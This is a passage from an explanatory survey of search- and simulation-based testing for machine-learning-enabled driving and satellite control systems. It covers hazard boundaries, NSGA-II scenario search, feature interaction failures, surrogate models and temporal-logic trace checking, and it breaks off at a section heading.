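For the fourth step, the researchers took a picture of a car on a desert highway and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two image networks of the time, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed a car there.

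They then ran the complete simulation with pictures that AlexNet got wrong:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no collision |

At 25 mph, the same kind of mistake caused a crash from 40 m but did no harm from 45 m. To check that the classifier caused the crash in the 27 mph case, the researchers moved the obstacle sideways in the picture to where they expected AlexNet to recognise it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09, and the car no longer crashed.

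By the rule for "always", −24.60 means that the simulated distance fell to −24.6 m, as if the car had driven through the obstacle and kept going. The negative values therefore do not measure how bad a crash is, and impact speed would be a better guide to injury.

Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but the search found an isolated error among many correct answers. The model misclassified a vehicle 4.88 m away. At that distance the car uses radar instead of the classifier, so the error did not affect safety. An offline test would have counted it like any other error.

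In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows in a driving simulator, without using the two artificial classifiers. The network was right on 95% of its validation images. When they ran simulations with images it got wrong, the car hit the cow in most of them. The car's brakes depended on the network's detections, and they described no radar backup.

The method assumes that the always-wrong classifier is the worst case. That is plausible for a single yes-or-no answer, but a real detector can alternate between right and wrong answers. In principle, this could repeatedly reset a decision to brake and cause a crash that neither artificial classifier causes. The third step would then discard a dangerous combination. The assumption is also harder to apply to a detector that reports positions, because a position can be wrong in countless ways and no single version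 of the detector is "always wrong".

The search for pictures varies only three features of one desert scene, so it leaves out rain, partly hidden vehicles and most of what happens on a road. The researchers also specified by hand how a distance in the simulation corresponds to a picture, although a simulator or image renderer could supply that link. Any crash the method finds is a real failure of the simulated system, but the system may still be unsafe if the method finds none.

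### The hazard boundary

Compositional falsification tests one classifier, so engineers must repeat the image search after retraining it. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) instead examined which outputs from any detector the rest of the system could tolerate. They call the border between tolerable and dangerous behaviour the hazard boundary. For example, a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian will still stop. A runtime monitor could use the hazard boundary to determine when the system should stop relying on the detector.

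The MLCSHE method removes the detector and feeds invented detections to the driving software. The experiment ran Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The search controlled seven features of the scenario, such as road, weather, time of day and number of pedestrians. It could also invent up to two obstacles, each defined by 11 numbers: a label, a start and end time, and the four coordinates of a box in the camera image at each of those times. The box moved in a straight line between the two positions, because boxes chosen separately for each moment had jumped around unrealistically. A run was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front.

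The boundary is not a sharp line. CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, and other networks in the car may react very differently to similar inputs, so neighbouring runs can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues therefore placed the boundary where 10% of the runs in a neighbourhood are unsafe. For each point, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share nearby and scored the point by:

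score = max(|upper limit − 0.1|, |lower limit − 0.1|) / 0.9

A low score means that the whole interval lies close to 10%. Suppose 4 of 40 nearby runs were unsafe. The share is 10%, but the interval runs from about 4% to 23%, which gives a score of 0.145. With 40 unsafe runs out of 400, the interval narrows to between 7% and 13% and the score falls to 0.037. To reach a low score, the search must therefore both approach the boundary and gather enough runs there.

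MLCSHE is an evolutionary search, so it recombines and randomly alters its best candidates. It keeps separate populations of scenarios and detector outputs, whereas a standard genetic algorithm would evolve all 29 numbers together. MLCSHE pairs members of one population with members of the other, simulates the pairs, and gives each member the best score that any of its pairs achieved.

Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with a standard genetic algorithm and random search. They ran each method 10 times, with about 1,300 simulations per run at around five minutes per simulation. The table gives the average number of boundary points found, counting only points that differed from one another by more than 20% of the largest possible difference.

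| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

No method could have passed the strictest limit, because a score below 0.01 requires more than 4,000 runs in a single neighbourhood, over three times the whole budget. At 0.03, only the genetic algorithm found anything, probably because it concentrated on a small area. MLCSHE's lead at 0.05 was not significant at the researchers' 1% level (p = 0.049). From 0.10 upwards, MLCSHE had a clear lead, finding about three times as many points as the genetic algorithm.

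MLCSHE is therefore better at finding many different places near the boundary than at locating it precisely. With a score of 0.10, the true unsafe share could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and with a score of 0.20, it could be up to 28%. An engineer who needs to tell a 5% risk from a 15% risk would have to run many more simulations around each point.

The confidence intervals are calculated as if the runs in a neighbourhood were independent. But the search returns to promising areas, so its runs are not a random sample, and the true uncertainty may be larger. The distance between two points is a simple average of differences in weather, road, box positions and so on. If a small change to one of these matters far more than a large change to another, the system may behave quite differently at points that count as neighbours.

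The straight-line boxes leave out some errors that matter in the braking example. MLCSHE can represent an obstacle that the detector reports late or loses early, but not one that the detector repeatedly loses and finds again.

The boundary depends on everything in the car except the detector. A new planner or different brakes could make a once harmless error dangerous, and engineers would then have to repeat the search. The experiment covered one driving system, one simulator, city driving and one safety requirement. It measured how many boundary points each search found, but did not test whether a monitor built from them would prevent collisions.

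## Searching simulations for dangerous driving scenarios

The hazard boundary search used invented detector errors, but most search-based testing runs the car's real software and varies the roads, weather and movements around it to find situations that end in a crash. Only a tiny share of all possible scenarios may be dangerous, so random simulation can take a long time to find a failure. A search algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next scenarios. Briand argues that search suits learned components because it needs only inputs and outputs.

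### One iteration of a search

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues encoded each emergency braking scenario as nine values. Four are settings for weather, visibility and road shape that stay fixed during a simulation, and the other five are starting values for the car and the pedestrian.

The search began with a population of 100 varied scenarios, which took about two hours to simulate. The researchers scored each simulation on three objectives:

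- The smallest distance between the pedestrian and the car's field of view. Lower is worse.
- The car's speed when it hits the pedestrian, or −1 if there is no collision. Higher is worse.
- The vision component's certainty that it has detected a pedestrian. Higher counts as worse, because the study looked for crashes despite working vision.

Each iteration, called a generation, then has five steps:

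1. **Selection.** The algorithm draws two scenarios at random and keeps the more dangerous one as a parent. It repeats this until it has enough parents.
2. **Recombination.** It mixes the values of two parents. Parents with car speeds of 40 and 60 km/h might produce new scenarios with 41 and 59 km/h.
3. **Mutation.** It randomly changes about one value in nine, for example by moving the pedestrian's starting point slightly.
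4. **Simulation.** It runs the new scenarios and computes their objectives.
5. **Replacement.** It keeps the best of the old and new scenarios as the next population.

Some combinations of values make no sense, such as reduced visibility without fog, so the researchers wrote recombination and mutation rules that keep the values consistent.

### Pareto dominance and NSGA-II

With three objectives, it is not always clear which of two scenarios is more dangerous. Briand (2018), in *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*, gives the usual definition: one candidate Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In testing, "good" means dangerous. Take three made-up braking scenarios:

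| Scenario | Distance to field of view | Speed at collision | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 40 km/h | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 m | 25 km/h | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 m | 20 km/h | 0.5 |

A and B both dominate C because each is worse for the pedestrian than C on all three objectives. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher impact speed but B has the smaller distance and the higher certainty.

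NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, sorts scenarios by dominance. It first groups the scenarios that no other scenario dominates, here A and B, into the Pareto front. It then finds the next front among the rest, here C. NSGA-II fills the next population with whole fronts, in order, until one no longer fits. From that front, it keeps the scenarios with the largest crowding distance, which are those whose objective values lie furthest from their neighbours'. This stops the population from filling up with near-identical results.

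Only A meets the braking study's definition of a critical scenario, because B's impact speed is below 30 km/h. Keeping B is still useful because a slightly faster car might make it critical.

### Steering the search with decision trees

Plain NSGA-II can get stuck in harmless parts of a large input space. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore combined it with a decision tree, which divides scenarios into groups by splitting on one variable at a time. Their method, NSGAII-DT, runs NSGA-II for five generations, builds a tree from all the scenarios simulated so far, and then searches only the groups where more than half of the scenarios were critical. It repeats these steps until time runs out. Building the tree requires no extra simulations.

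One early tree covered 1,200 scenarios. Each row of this table adds a condition to the row above:

| Condition | Scenarios | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 1,200 | 21% |
| The road curves with a radius of 10 to 40 m | 564 | 41% |
| The pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or faster | 412 | 51% |
| The pedestrian's direction is below 218.6° | 230 | 69% |

The last group contains less than a fifth of the scenarios but over 60% of the critical ones. On the remaining roads, which were straight, ramped or very tightly curved, only 2% of scenarios were critical. These percentages describe only the scenarios the algorithm simulated and don't show how often such crashes would happen in traffic.

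The split by road shape also partly reflects how the researchers set up the scenarios. Pedestrians could head in directions from 120° to 250° on curved roads and from 40° to 160° on other roads, and their starting areas differed too. The tree therefore does not show that the curve alone caused the difference. The speed rule is not final either, because a later tree also contained a critical region for pedestrians slower than 6.1 km/h.

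The researchers ran plain NSGA-II and NSGAII-DT 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. Across its 15 runs, plain NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios, of which 411 were critical. NSGAII-DT produced 1,045, of which 731 were critical, 78% more critical scenarios than plain NSGA-II. It also did better on three standard measures of Pareto-front quality, although one of the differences was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

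As the search went on, the critical regions narrowed from an average of 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%. The share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%, but this was measured on the same scenarios used to build the trees. The researchers did not test the trees' predictions on new ones.

A focused search can miss dangerous scenarios. In the early tree, 28% of the scenarios with a pedestrian direction of 218.6° or more were critical, or about 50 scenarios. The group falls below the 50% limit, so the next round of search would skip it.

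Other researchers have since built on the method. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) uses it in a replication study. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) replaces the tree with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw slanted boundaries between critical and harmless scenarios. It compares the two on an automated parking system. A slanted boundary may fit the data better, but engineers can read a tree's conditions directly.

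### What engineers did with the rules

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed three critical regions from their best-fitting tree to three senior IEE engineers, two of whom had not previously been involved in the research. One region covered cars going faster than about 36 km/h on a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 m while a pedestrian crosses slowly. The engineers found the regions understandable and consistent with their experience, because a pedestrian on a curve enters the camera's view late, leaving little time to brake.

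They named three uses for these regions. A region that contradicts what engineers know may point to a bug. Other regions may justify a hardware change, such as a camera with a wider view or a second camera. The car could also warn the driver to slow down in regions where the system cannot prevent the crash.

Only the first of these suggestions had already happened. In early results, curved roads did not appear among the critical regions, and the researchers found an error in the time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as harmless. The engineers' other suggestions were plans, and the study does not report that IEE changed a camera or added a warning.

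### Features that conflict

Engineers can also search for conflicts between a car's functions, which they call features. A feature interaction failure occurs when features that are safe alone cause a safety violation together. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, studied two versions of SafeDrive, an IEE system with four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four send commands to the brakes and throttle, and an integration component decides which commands to carry out.

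Suppose the car ahead speeds up to clear an intersection as the light turns from orange to red. Cruise control requests acceleration to follow it, while traffic sign recognition requests braking. The right choice depends on whether the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the car behind it. Engineers therefore cannot always resolve the conflict by giving the features a fixed order of priority.

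The researchers wanted to test every branch of the integration component's rules against every safety requirement. They gave each combination of a branch and a requirement its own objective, with a score from 0 to 3:

- **Above 2:** the scenario has not triggered the branch.
- **Above 1, up to 2:** it has triggered the branch, but the integration component has not unsafely overridden the feature responsible for the requirement. An unsafe override might apply the brakes less strongly than pedestrian protection requested.
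- **Above 0, up to 1:** an unsafe override has occurred, but the car has not violated the requirement.
- **0:** the car has violated the requirement.

Within each range, the score falls as the scenario gets closer to the next stage. The researchers rescaled each distance x to x/(x + 1), so in the third range a car that passes 4 m from a pedestrian scores 0.8, and one that passes 1 m away scores 0.5.

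This produces far more objectives than NSGA-II can handle well. With dozens of objectives, almost every scenario is the best at something, so few scenarios dominate others and sorting them does little to guide the search. The researchers therefore built their algorithm, FITEST, on MOSA, a many-objective algorithm that looks for a separate test for each objective. Once a test achieves an objective, MOSA archives the test and drops the objective from the search. FITEST also shrinks the population as objectives are dropped, so that it runs fewer simulations, which can take minutes each.

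They compared three ways of guiding FITEST, with 20 runs of 12 hours for each. To confirm an interaction failure, they checked that the violation disappeared when the responsible feature ran alone. The table gives the average number of failures found:

| Guidance | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, closeness and unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

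Every run executed all the branches of the integration component, so testing to full code coverage missed most of the failures, even in ordinary decision rules, the kind of code that coverage was designed for.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed four randomly chosen failures to IEE experts. The experts had not known about any of them, agreed that interactions caused them, and found ways to change the integration rules. The experts did not review the other failures, and two of those may come from the same faulty rule, because the search counts each branch and requirement separately.

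Briand describes the features' behaviour as based on machine learning, but the faults lay in the rules that combined the features, so retraining a network would not be the obvious remedy. *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* proposes a method that locates the faulty lines and repairs them automatically, starting with the most severe failures.

### One objective for each point on a face

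Many-objective search also works on a single network. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) used it to test IEE's network that locates 27 points on a driver's face. IEE wanted to use the network in a system that warns the driver, or takes control, when the driver is not watching the road.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the error for each point as the distance between its true and predicted positions, divided by the height or width of the face, whichever was larger. They counted an error of 0.05 or more as severe. On 2,738 simulated test images, the network's average error was 0.018, below that threshold. An average over 27 points can hide a large error at one corner of an eye, so they searched for severe errors with each point as a separate objective.

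A simulator generated each face image and the correct positions of its points in about six seconds. The search varied three angles of the head, each between −30° and +30°, and chose among ten face models. Each run lasted two hours, enough for roughly 1,200 images. Over 20 runs, random search caused severe errors at 41% of the points on average, while the many-objective algorithms caused them at more than 93%.

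That figure counts every point where at least one image causes a severe error, even if the network handles thousands of other images well, so it is not a failure rate. Many of the errors were also unavoidable, because a shadow or the angle of the head can hide a point completely. The software then has to rely on other points.

Ul Haq and colleagues then used machine learning to derive rules for when the network badly misplaces each point. If a rule links errors to a range of head angles, IEE can generate more images in that range and retrain the network. Where retraining cannot help, the rule still shows when the point is unreliable. The rules can include only what the search varied, so they can link errors to the head's position or to features of the face models such as skin colour. Errors caused by a shadow would be linked to it only indirectly, through the head angles that cast it.

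The experiment also weakened the case for FITEST's shrinking population. MOSA, which keeps its population size constant, found significantly more severe errors and would beat FITEST in about 84% of randomly chosen pairs of runs. Shrinking the population may still help when simulations take minutes each, as they did for SafeDrive.

### Changing a scenario while it runs

In the braking study, the pedestrian walked in a straight line from start to finish. Real pedestrians stop or turn back, and other drivers change lanes. Letting a tester change the scenario as it runs makes the search much harder. If the tester can choose among five changes at each of 10 moments, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences. With 20 moments, there are about 95 trillion.

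*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) addresses this with MORLOT, a method that applies reinforcement learning, the general technique that also produced InnoCube's controller, to testing. The learner observes the traffic situation, changes it and receives a reward when the tested car gets closer to violating a requirement. It might learn, for instance, that slowing the car ahead is most dangerous just after the tested car has sped up. An ordinary genetic search gets a score only for the whole scenario, so it has to discover such timing by trial and error.

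Reinforcement learning usually optimizes for a single goal, so MORLOT combines it with many-objective search to look for violations of many requirements. The evaluation used an open-source driving system in a high-fidelity simulator.

### Unrealistic scenarios

An algorithm rewarded for crashes may find crashes that could never happen. In the SafeDrive study, recombination could produce invalid scenarios in which the leading car was behind the tested one. FITEST detected such cases and drew new values for the leading car and the traffic sign.

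It is harder to rule out scenarios that are valid in the simulator but implausible on a road. The braking study allowed speeds of up to 90 km/h and curves with radii of 5 to 40 m. A car that follows a 20 m curve at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) needs a sideways acceleration of:

v² / r = 16.7² / 20 ≈ 13.9 m/s²

That is about 1.4 times gravity, more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 37 km/h on a 40 m curve, the lateral acceleration is only 2.6 m/s², which is easy to drive. The critical region that IEE's engineers saw includes both cases, so only part of it is realistic. Limiting speed according to curvature would have removed the impossible part.

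Road generators have similar limits. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used roads from a testing competition that requires each road to be continuous, stay within the map and not cross itself. These rules exclude impossible roads, but also intersections and roundabouts, where many real conflicts happen. A crash may also depend on the simulator, so *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeats an NSGA-II search in two simulators.

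Writing every constraint by hand takes time. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Jodat (2026) describes getting valid and realistic inputs as one of the main difficulties of simulation-based testing. Jodat uses earlier tests to learn readable rules that can filter out uninformative tests. To check the rules, Jodat used GPT, a language model, to find related sentences in the systems' documentation, and human annotators judged whether those sentences agreed with the rules.

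Language models can also write scenarios. A tester could ask one to turn an accident report into a road layout and a set of movements. Such a scenario is more plausible than a random combination of values because it is based on a real accident. But the model may misread the report or put a car where no car could be, so the scenario needs the same validity checks. The car under test may also handle that accident easily but fail in a slightly different one, so a search could start from this scenario and vary the speeds and positions.

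### Duplicate failures and wasted runs

The 78% gain in the braking study is in the number of distinct scenarios, not the number of distinct causes. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues treated two scenarios as distinct if they differed in one fixed value, such as the amount of rain, or differed significantly in one of the other values. The same crash in moderate and in heavy rain therefore counts twice. In principle, most of the 731 critical scenarios could stem from one weakness, that pedestrians come into view late on curves. Decision trees make this more likely because they send the search back to regions that have already produced failures.

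NSGA-II's crowding distance compares objective values, so it can discard one of two very different scenarios because both end in a collision at 40 km/h. The road generator AmbieGen addresses diversity more directly. According to *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023), its two NSGA-II objectives are to reveal faults and to keep the roads diverse.

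Different roads may still lead to the same kind of encounter, so *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, which uses NSGA-II to search for scenarios with many different interactions among automated cars and their surroundings. It also keeps the number of cars low, which should make it easier to see which of them mattered. Differences in interactions probably indicate different causes of failure better than differences in rain or starting speed do, though two different interactions can still expose the same bug.

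Testers can also save time by skipping runs that are unlikely to fail. Besides surrogate models, which approximate a slow simulation, they can use classifiers that predict only whether a test will fail. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues trained such classifiers on a balanced sample of 6,122 tests from more than 32,000. The classifiers did best when they used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. The car's behaviour is known only after a test has run, so classifiers that use both could help testers choose which old tests to repeat after a software update, but predictions for a new road have to rely on its shape alone.

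### Crashes that no system could prevent

The car from the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h and able to brake at 8 m/s², will hit a pedestrian who steps out less than about 7.7 m ahead at more than 30 km/h, even if it detects them and brakes immediately. This would count as critical in the braking study, provided the vision component recognises the pedestrian, although neither a perfect detector nor an alert driver could have stopped in time. A search algorithm that rewards high impact speeds will tend to find such cases.

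Testers can use Dreossi and colleagues' perfect classifier to identify the crashes that better perception would not prevent. They can extend this check by repeating the scenario with an idealised system that also reacts instantly. The SafeDrive study includes a similar check. Each interaction failure disappears when the responsible feature runs alone, which shows that the system already contained a safe response but failed to use it.

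Testers should still keep the unavoidable cases, but store them separately from the software faults. The collision with the pedestrian 7.7 m ahead can't be avoided only because the car arrived at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same brakes would stop the car in about 4.3 m. If many such cases occur on curved residential streets, the remedy may be to make the car slow down before anyone steps out.

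## Testing satellite control software when simulations are slow

The satellite software in the Luxembourg projects was conventional, but a learned controller for the same spacecraft would have to pass the same tests, and its testers would be just as short of time. LuxSpace's model of a satellite's attitude control takes about 84 minutes to simulate, compared with 1.2 minutes for a braking scenario, because each test has to cover 24 hours in orbit to exercise the system properly. The braking search started with 100 scenarios, and running that many satellite simulations would take almost six days.

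### Searching an approximation first

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a method that searches mostly on a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slow simulation.

The LuxSpace model consists of 2,192 blocks in Simulink, a graphical language for modelling control systems. A test sets the temperatures of four parts over the day: the magnetometer, the gyroscope, the reaction wheel and the magnetorquer (a coil that turns the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field). The tester picks 16 temperatures for each part, within a range of roughly −20 to 50 degrees, and joins them with a smooth curve, so a test comes down to 64 numbers. The model then computes the satellite's attitude. One requirement is that the attitude never differs from the target by more than 2 degrees, which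 gives each test a robustness score:

score = smallest value of (2 − error) over the 24 hours

A test with a largest error of 1.7 degrees scores 0.3, and one with 2.4 degrees scores −0.4, which is a violation. (Menghi and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, but that contradicts their own rule that negative scores mean violations.)

ARIsTEO works in five steps:

1. Run the real model once and record its inputs and outputs. One run yields about 2.8 million data points.
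2. Fit an equation that predicts the next output from recent outputs and inputs. This is the surrogate.
3. Search for temperatures that make the surrogate violate the requirement, using up to 100 surrogate runs.
4. Run the real model on the candidate from step 3. If it also violates the requirement, stop.
5. If it does not, add the new data to the old, refit the equation and return to step 3.

The simplest equation of this kind is:

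y(t) = a · y(t − 1) + b · u(t − 1)

where y is the output and u the input. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, an output of 1.0 and an input of 2.0 give a next output of 1.1. Fitting means choosing a and b so that the predictions have the smallest mean squared error. Menghi and colleagues compared 35 more elaborate versions on five small public models. They chose a linear one because it needed the fewest rounds, although another found violations slightly more often (in 52.4% of runs against 46.4%).

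In timing runs on the LuxSpace model, a plain search took 8,336 seconds, or 2.3 hours, per test. A hundred tests would take 9.6 days, or 5.8 days if each took only the 84 minutes quoted for a simulation. After a slower first round, each round of ARIsTEO took 9,865 seconds, only 25 minutes more than one plain test, and could include 100 surrogate runs. Ten rounds take about 29 hours and can examine 1,000 candidates, which would take a plain search more than three months.

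LuxSpace supplied three requirements of increasing severity and two sets of temperature ranges, one narrower and more realistic than the other. ARIsTEO found a violation for all six combinations, each in about four hours. S-Taliro, an established tool that runs the real model for every test, found no violations of the two more severe requirements in the same time.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because four hours is enough for only one or two real simulations. S-Taliro's eight runs covered about a dozen simulations in total, and a longer search might well have succeeded. ARIsTEO also never needed its refitting step on the satellite, because the first candidate was a real violation every time. Menghi and colleagues do not report what caused the violations or whether LuxSpace changed anything.

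A proper statistical comparison on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years of computing, so the researchers used the five small models and repeated each run 100 times. On three of them, ARIsTEO found violations in 75% of runs and S-Taliro in 35%. On the other two, both smart-home models, ARIsTEO found violations in 6% of runs and S-Taliro in 7%. On average, ARIsTEO succeeded about twice as often. The abstract understates this gain by reporting it as 24% more violations, when the difference is 24 percentage points.

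### Surrogates for a whole driving system

A car must meet many requirements, and a scenario likely to violate one may be harmless for another. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) therefore fits separate surrogates for each requirement. The paper tests its method, SAMOTA, on Pylot in the CARLA simulator, the same pairing as in the hazard boundary experiment. The six requirements included staying in the lane, avoiding pedestrians and obeying traffic lights. Each simulation took 5 to 10 minutes, so the two-hour budget allowed roughly 12 to 24.

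SAMOTA alternates between a global and a local search. The global search fits three kinds of surrogate to all the simulations so far and combines their predictions. After searching these surrogates, it simulates two scenarios for each requirement that no test has yet violated. One has the most dangerous prediction. The other has the largest gap between the three surrogates' highest and lowest danger scores, and is chosen because simulating it will improve the surrogates most. For example, predicted scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 have a gap of 0.6.

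The local search takes the most dangerous 20% of past scenarios for each requirement and groups the ones that lie close together. It fits one surrogate to each group, searches that surrogate for the best candidate and simulates it. Ul Haq and colleagues also tried a single surrogate for the whole 20%, but it did significantly worse because it had to fit scenarios that were far apart.

Over 20 runs of each method, SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than random search did, and it would beat random search in about 81% of pairs made up of one randomly chosen run of each. MOSA and FITEST, the many-objective algorithms without surrogates, were not significantly better than random search. These two algorithms had time for only about five generations, while SAMOTA went through more than 800 on its surrogates.

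Without earlier results, SAMOTA builds its first global surrogates from only six simulations, and it trailed MOSA early in the run before overtaking it. Starting with 587 simulated scenarios removed this early disadvantage but made no significant difference after two hours. Simulating them takes two to four days, so they are worth using only if they already exist from earlier tests.

Ul Haq and colleagues expect SAMOTA's lead to shrink if the other algorithms get much more time. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reports a similar result from applying the braking study's decision-tree search to an automated parking system. The tree-guided search's early lead over plain NSGA-II in Pareto-front quality had disappeared after five hours, although it still found 2.7 times as many distinct critical scenarios.

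### Choosing between a fast and a slow simulator

Developers often already have a simpler simulator that approximates the slow one. It may give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles instead of simulating lidar, and calculate the car's motion with a few basic equations. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the fast and slow simulators will agree on whether a scenario passes or fails. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the fast simulator; otherwise, it runs in the slow one. Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement is easier to predict than the behaviour of a complete driving system.

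The classifiers' training data came from 592 scenarios run in both simulators. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because harmless scenarios passed in both. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

The table gives the average number of failures each method found in equal time, all confirmed in the slow simulator. The number in brackets is the share of failure types the method covered. Sorokin and colleagues found these types by clustering the failures from all methods by features such as speed and distance.

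| Scenario | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Car cutting in | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Motorway lane change | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

SimFusion also needed 31% fewer slow simulations than the search that used only the slow simulator. However, collecting its training data for the pedestrian test took 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues spread that time over six three-hour searches and get 62 seconds per failure, compared with 99 for the surrogate. For a team that runs only one search, the figure rises to about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone, so SimFusion saves time when a team tests repeatedly.

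All three scenarios involve cars. A satellite team could try the same idea with a simplified model of the spacecraft, as long as it accepts the same inputs as the full model.

### Failures that a surrogate hides

ARIsTEO and SAMOTA confirm every violation in the real simulation, so a false alarm wastes computing time but does not reach the engineers. Neither method checks for tests that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe, and the search discards most of these without revealing that they would have failed.

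A surrogate is most likely to mislead the search for failures where the real system changes abruptly. Suppose a satellite switches to a backup sensor when its gyroscope gets hotter than 45 degrees, and the switch throws the pointing off by 3 degrees. If the gyroscope stayed below 40 degrees in the runs used to fit the surrogate, the surrogate would predict nothing unusual above 45 degrees, and the search would test other conditions instead. A linear surrogate could not reproduce the jump even if the runs included it.

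In the pedestrian test, searching with the surrogate found more than twice as many failures as searching with the slow simulator alone, but those failures covered 11% of the failure types, compared with 60% for the simulator alone. A search that uses a surrogate can keep returning to one dangerous region, as can a search guided by decision trees.

SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test.

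*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* compares 14 methods that differ in what the surrogate predicts. In six, the surrogate predicts only the system's behaviour, and the method then computes exactly whether that behaviour meets the requirement, as ARIsTEO does. In the other eight, including SAMOTA, the surrogate predicts the score directly, which adds a further source of error. An engineer can also plot a predicted attitude curve and see that it looks wrong, but can't check a single predicted score this way.

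A simple way to check the surrogate is to use some of the simulation time to run a random sample of the tests it predicts are safe. If the sample has 59 tests and all of them pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the tests predicted to be safe would fail. At 84 minutes each, the 59 simulations take about three and a half days on one computer.

### Checking requirements on recorded signals

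All of these searches need requirements that a computer can evaluate. So do engineers who want to check recordings, called traces, from a simulator or from a satellite in orbit. Turning an ordinary sentence into a formula often reveals that it has more than one meaning. Take "after a command to turn, the satellite must settle within 1 degree in 200 seconds". In signal temporal logic, with F for "eventually" and G for "always", it could mean either of these:

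F[0,200] (error < 1)

F[0,200] G (error < 1)

The upper formula requires only that the error drops below 1 degree at some moment in the first 200 seconds. The lower one requires it to drop below 1 degree by then and stay there. Here is a made-up trace:

| Seconds after the command | 0 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in degrees | 30 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

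The satellite satisfies the upper formula by 150 seconds, even though it then swings past its target. Whether it passes the lower one depends on how the checker fills the gap between the records at 180 and 210 seconds. If the checker draws a straight line between them, the error falls below 1 degree at 195 seconds and the satellite passes. If the checker holds the last recorded value, the error stays at 1.4 degrees until 210 seconds and the satellite fails.

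*Trace-Checking CPS Properties* (2020) describes satellite traces with gaps like this. They came from an industrial partner that recorded at a variable rate, so many records lacked values for some signals.

Engineers also need a language that can express their requirements. SB-TemPsy-DSL is a language for describing how signals should behave over time, and a program called SB-TemPsy-Check checks traces against these descriptions. The 2020 evaluation included 747 combinations of a satellite trace and a requirement. In 337 of them (45%), neither SB-TemPsy-DSL nor signal temporal logic could express the requirement. Both lack a way to say that some number exists without fixing it in advance, as in "the wheel must settle at a constant speed" when the speed itself does not matter. The researchers built another checker, ThEodorE, with a more expressive language.

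An engineer can't tell what went wrong from a verdict of "violated" alone. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022) uses as an example a six-second extract from a satellite trace, with eight records of the pointing error and the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit. An engineer can read that many records but not a full day of them, so the paper adds a method that automatically looks for the cause of a violation.

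### Planting faults in flight software

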